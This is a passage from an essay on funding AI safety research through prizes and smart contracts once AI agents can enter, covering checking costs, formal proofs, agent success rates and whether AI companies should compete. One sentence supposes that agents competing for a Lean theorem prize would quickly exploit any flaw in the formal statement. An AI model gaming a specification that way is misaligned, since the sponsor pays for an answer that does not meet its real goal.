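Cheap attempts help a sponsor only if checking is cheap as well. The average cost of getting one success is

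(a + v) / p

where a is the cost of an attempt, v is the cost of checking it and p is the chance that it works. The table uses invented figures.

| Contestant and check | Cost of attempt | Cost of check | Chance of success | Total cost per success | Checking cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, expert judge | $20,000 | $400 | 5% | $408,000 | $8,000 |
| AI agent, expert judge | $50 | $400 | 0.5% | $90,000 | $80,000 |
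| AI agent, automatic check | $50 | $1 | 0.5% | $10,200 | $200 |

With an expert judge, agents lower the total cost of success but raise the cost of judging tenfold, and the sponsor pays for the judging. The sponsor could limit each team's entries or charge a deposit that it refunds for serious work. A $400 deposit would cover the judging in this example, but it would discourage some of the outsiders that prizes are meant to attract.

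A sponsor may want people to check the work even when a computer could do it. The Clay Mathematics Institute published *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) in response to the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), formal verification alone doesn't meet the rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. That may take years: Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). For a small controller, a safety funder might accept a proof that nobody understands, but it would probably want people to understand why a general training method works.

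Agents would also do better in some contests than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that they failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. A safety contest that requires substantial engineering would still need skilled people, at least for now.

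### Promises that pay themselves

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose pull funding designed for AI agents. In their "computable advance market commitment", a donor locks money into a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when it receives proof that someone has met a condition. In their example, an AI system finds a new route to treating a neglected tropical disease, a laboratory confirms it, and the contract releases the money. Despite the name, this is closer to an inducement prize than to the vaccine scheme, because the contract pays for a discovery rather than for each dose supplied.

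The difficulty is getting reliable evidence into the program. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using laboratory instruments that cryptographically sign their measurements, so nobody can alter the data later. They also suggest withholding part of a payment until an independent laboratory repeats the experiment, and not telling that laboratory whose work it is checking, so the two can't agree to share the money.

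For AI safety, the natural first use of a smart contract would be a prize for proving a theorem. The donor could publish a formal statement in Lean, and the contract would pay for the first valid proof. AI agents could make attempts around the clock without a judge having to review them, and contestants wouldn't have to trust the donor to pay. But the donor could not refuse to pay a bad winner, and agents would quickly find any flaw in the statement. It would therefore be essential to offer a reward for finding flaws before the main prize opens, which is useful in any theorem contest. A smart contract would not work for a target such as honest behaviour, because no program can confirm it.

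### If the laboratories win

The AI companies that make agents are the contestants best placed to use thousands of them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. The average ELK prize of about $7,800 would cover just over three days of use at the median rate. An independent researcher using AI at that rate would pay $600,000 at list prices over 250 working days, while an AI company would pay only its own computing costs.

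The companies also plan to do much of this work anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives solving alignment as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, which the company hopes to have by March 2028. A $100 million prize is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, so it would hardly change the plans of a company that size. If such a company won, the sponsor would have paid for research the company was already doing, perhaps with money that came from the company's own shares.

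Such a prize could still achieve something if it paid companies to publish useful safety methods they might otherwise keep private. A company might accept $100 million to share a method that gives it little advantage over competitors. The sponsor would be buying access to the method, so it should judge the prize by how many other developers adopt it.

A sponsor could also exclude the largest companies, but this might turn away the best entry. Independent teams would still rent those companies' models, so part of the prize money would go to the companies as fees. Tomašev and colleagues want governments to subsidise computing for basic research, and a prize sponsor could offer something similar to teams that pass a first round. This would be another form of push funding, and it might matter more to many independent teams than the final prize.

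It may be worth paying to keep outsiders in the field even when companies are faster. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Outsiders can pursue ideas that don't suit a company's products, and they have less to lose by reporting that a popular method doesn't work.

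One compromise would let companies compete for the title but reserve the cash for everyone else. OpenAI's indifference to the Navier–Stokes prize money suggests that a company will enter without pay if the problem is famous enough. Few people outside AI safety have heard of any particular problem in the field, so the sponsor would first have to make its problem well known.
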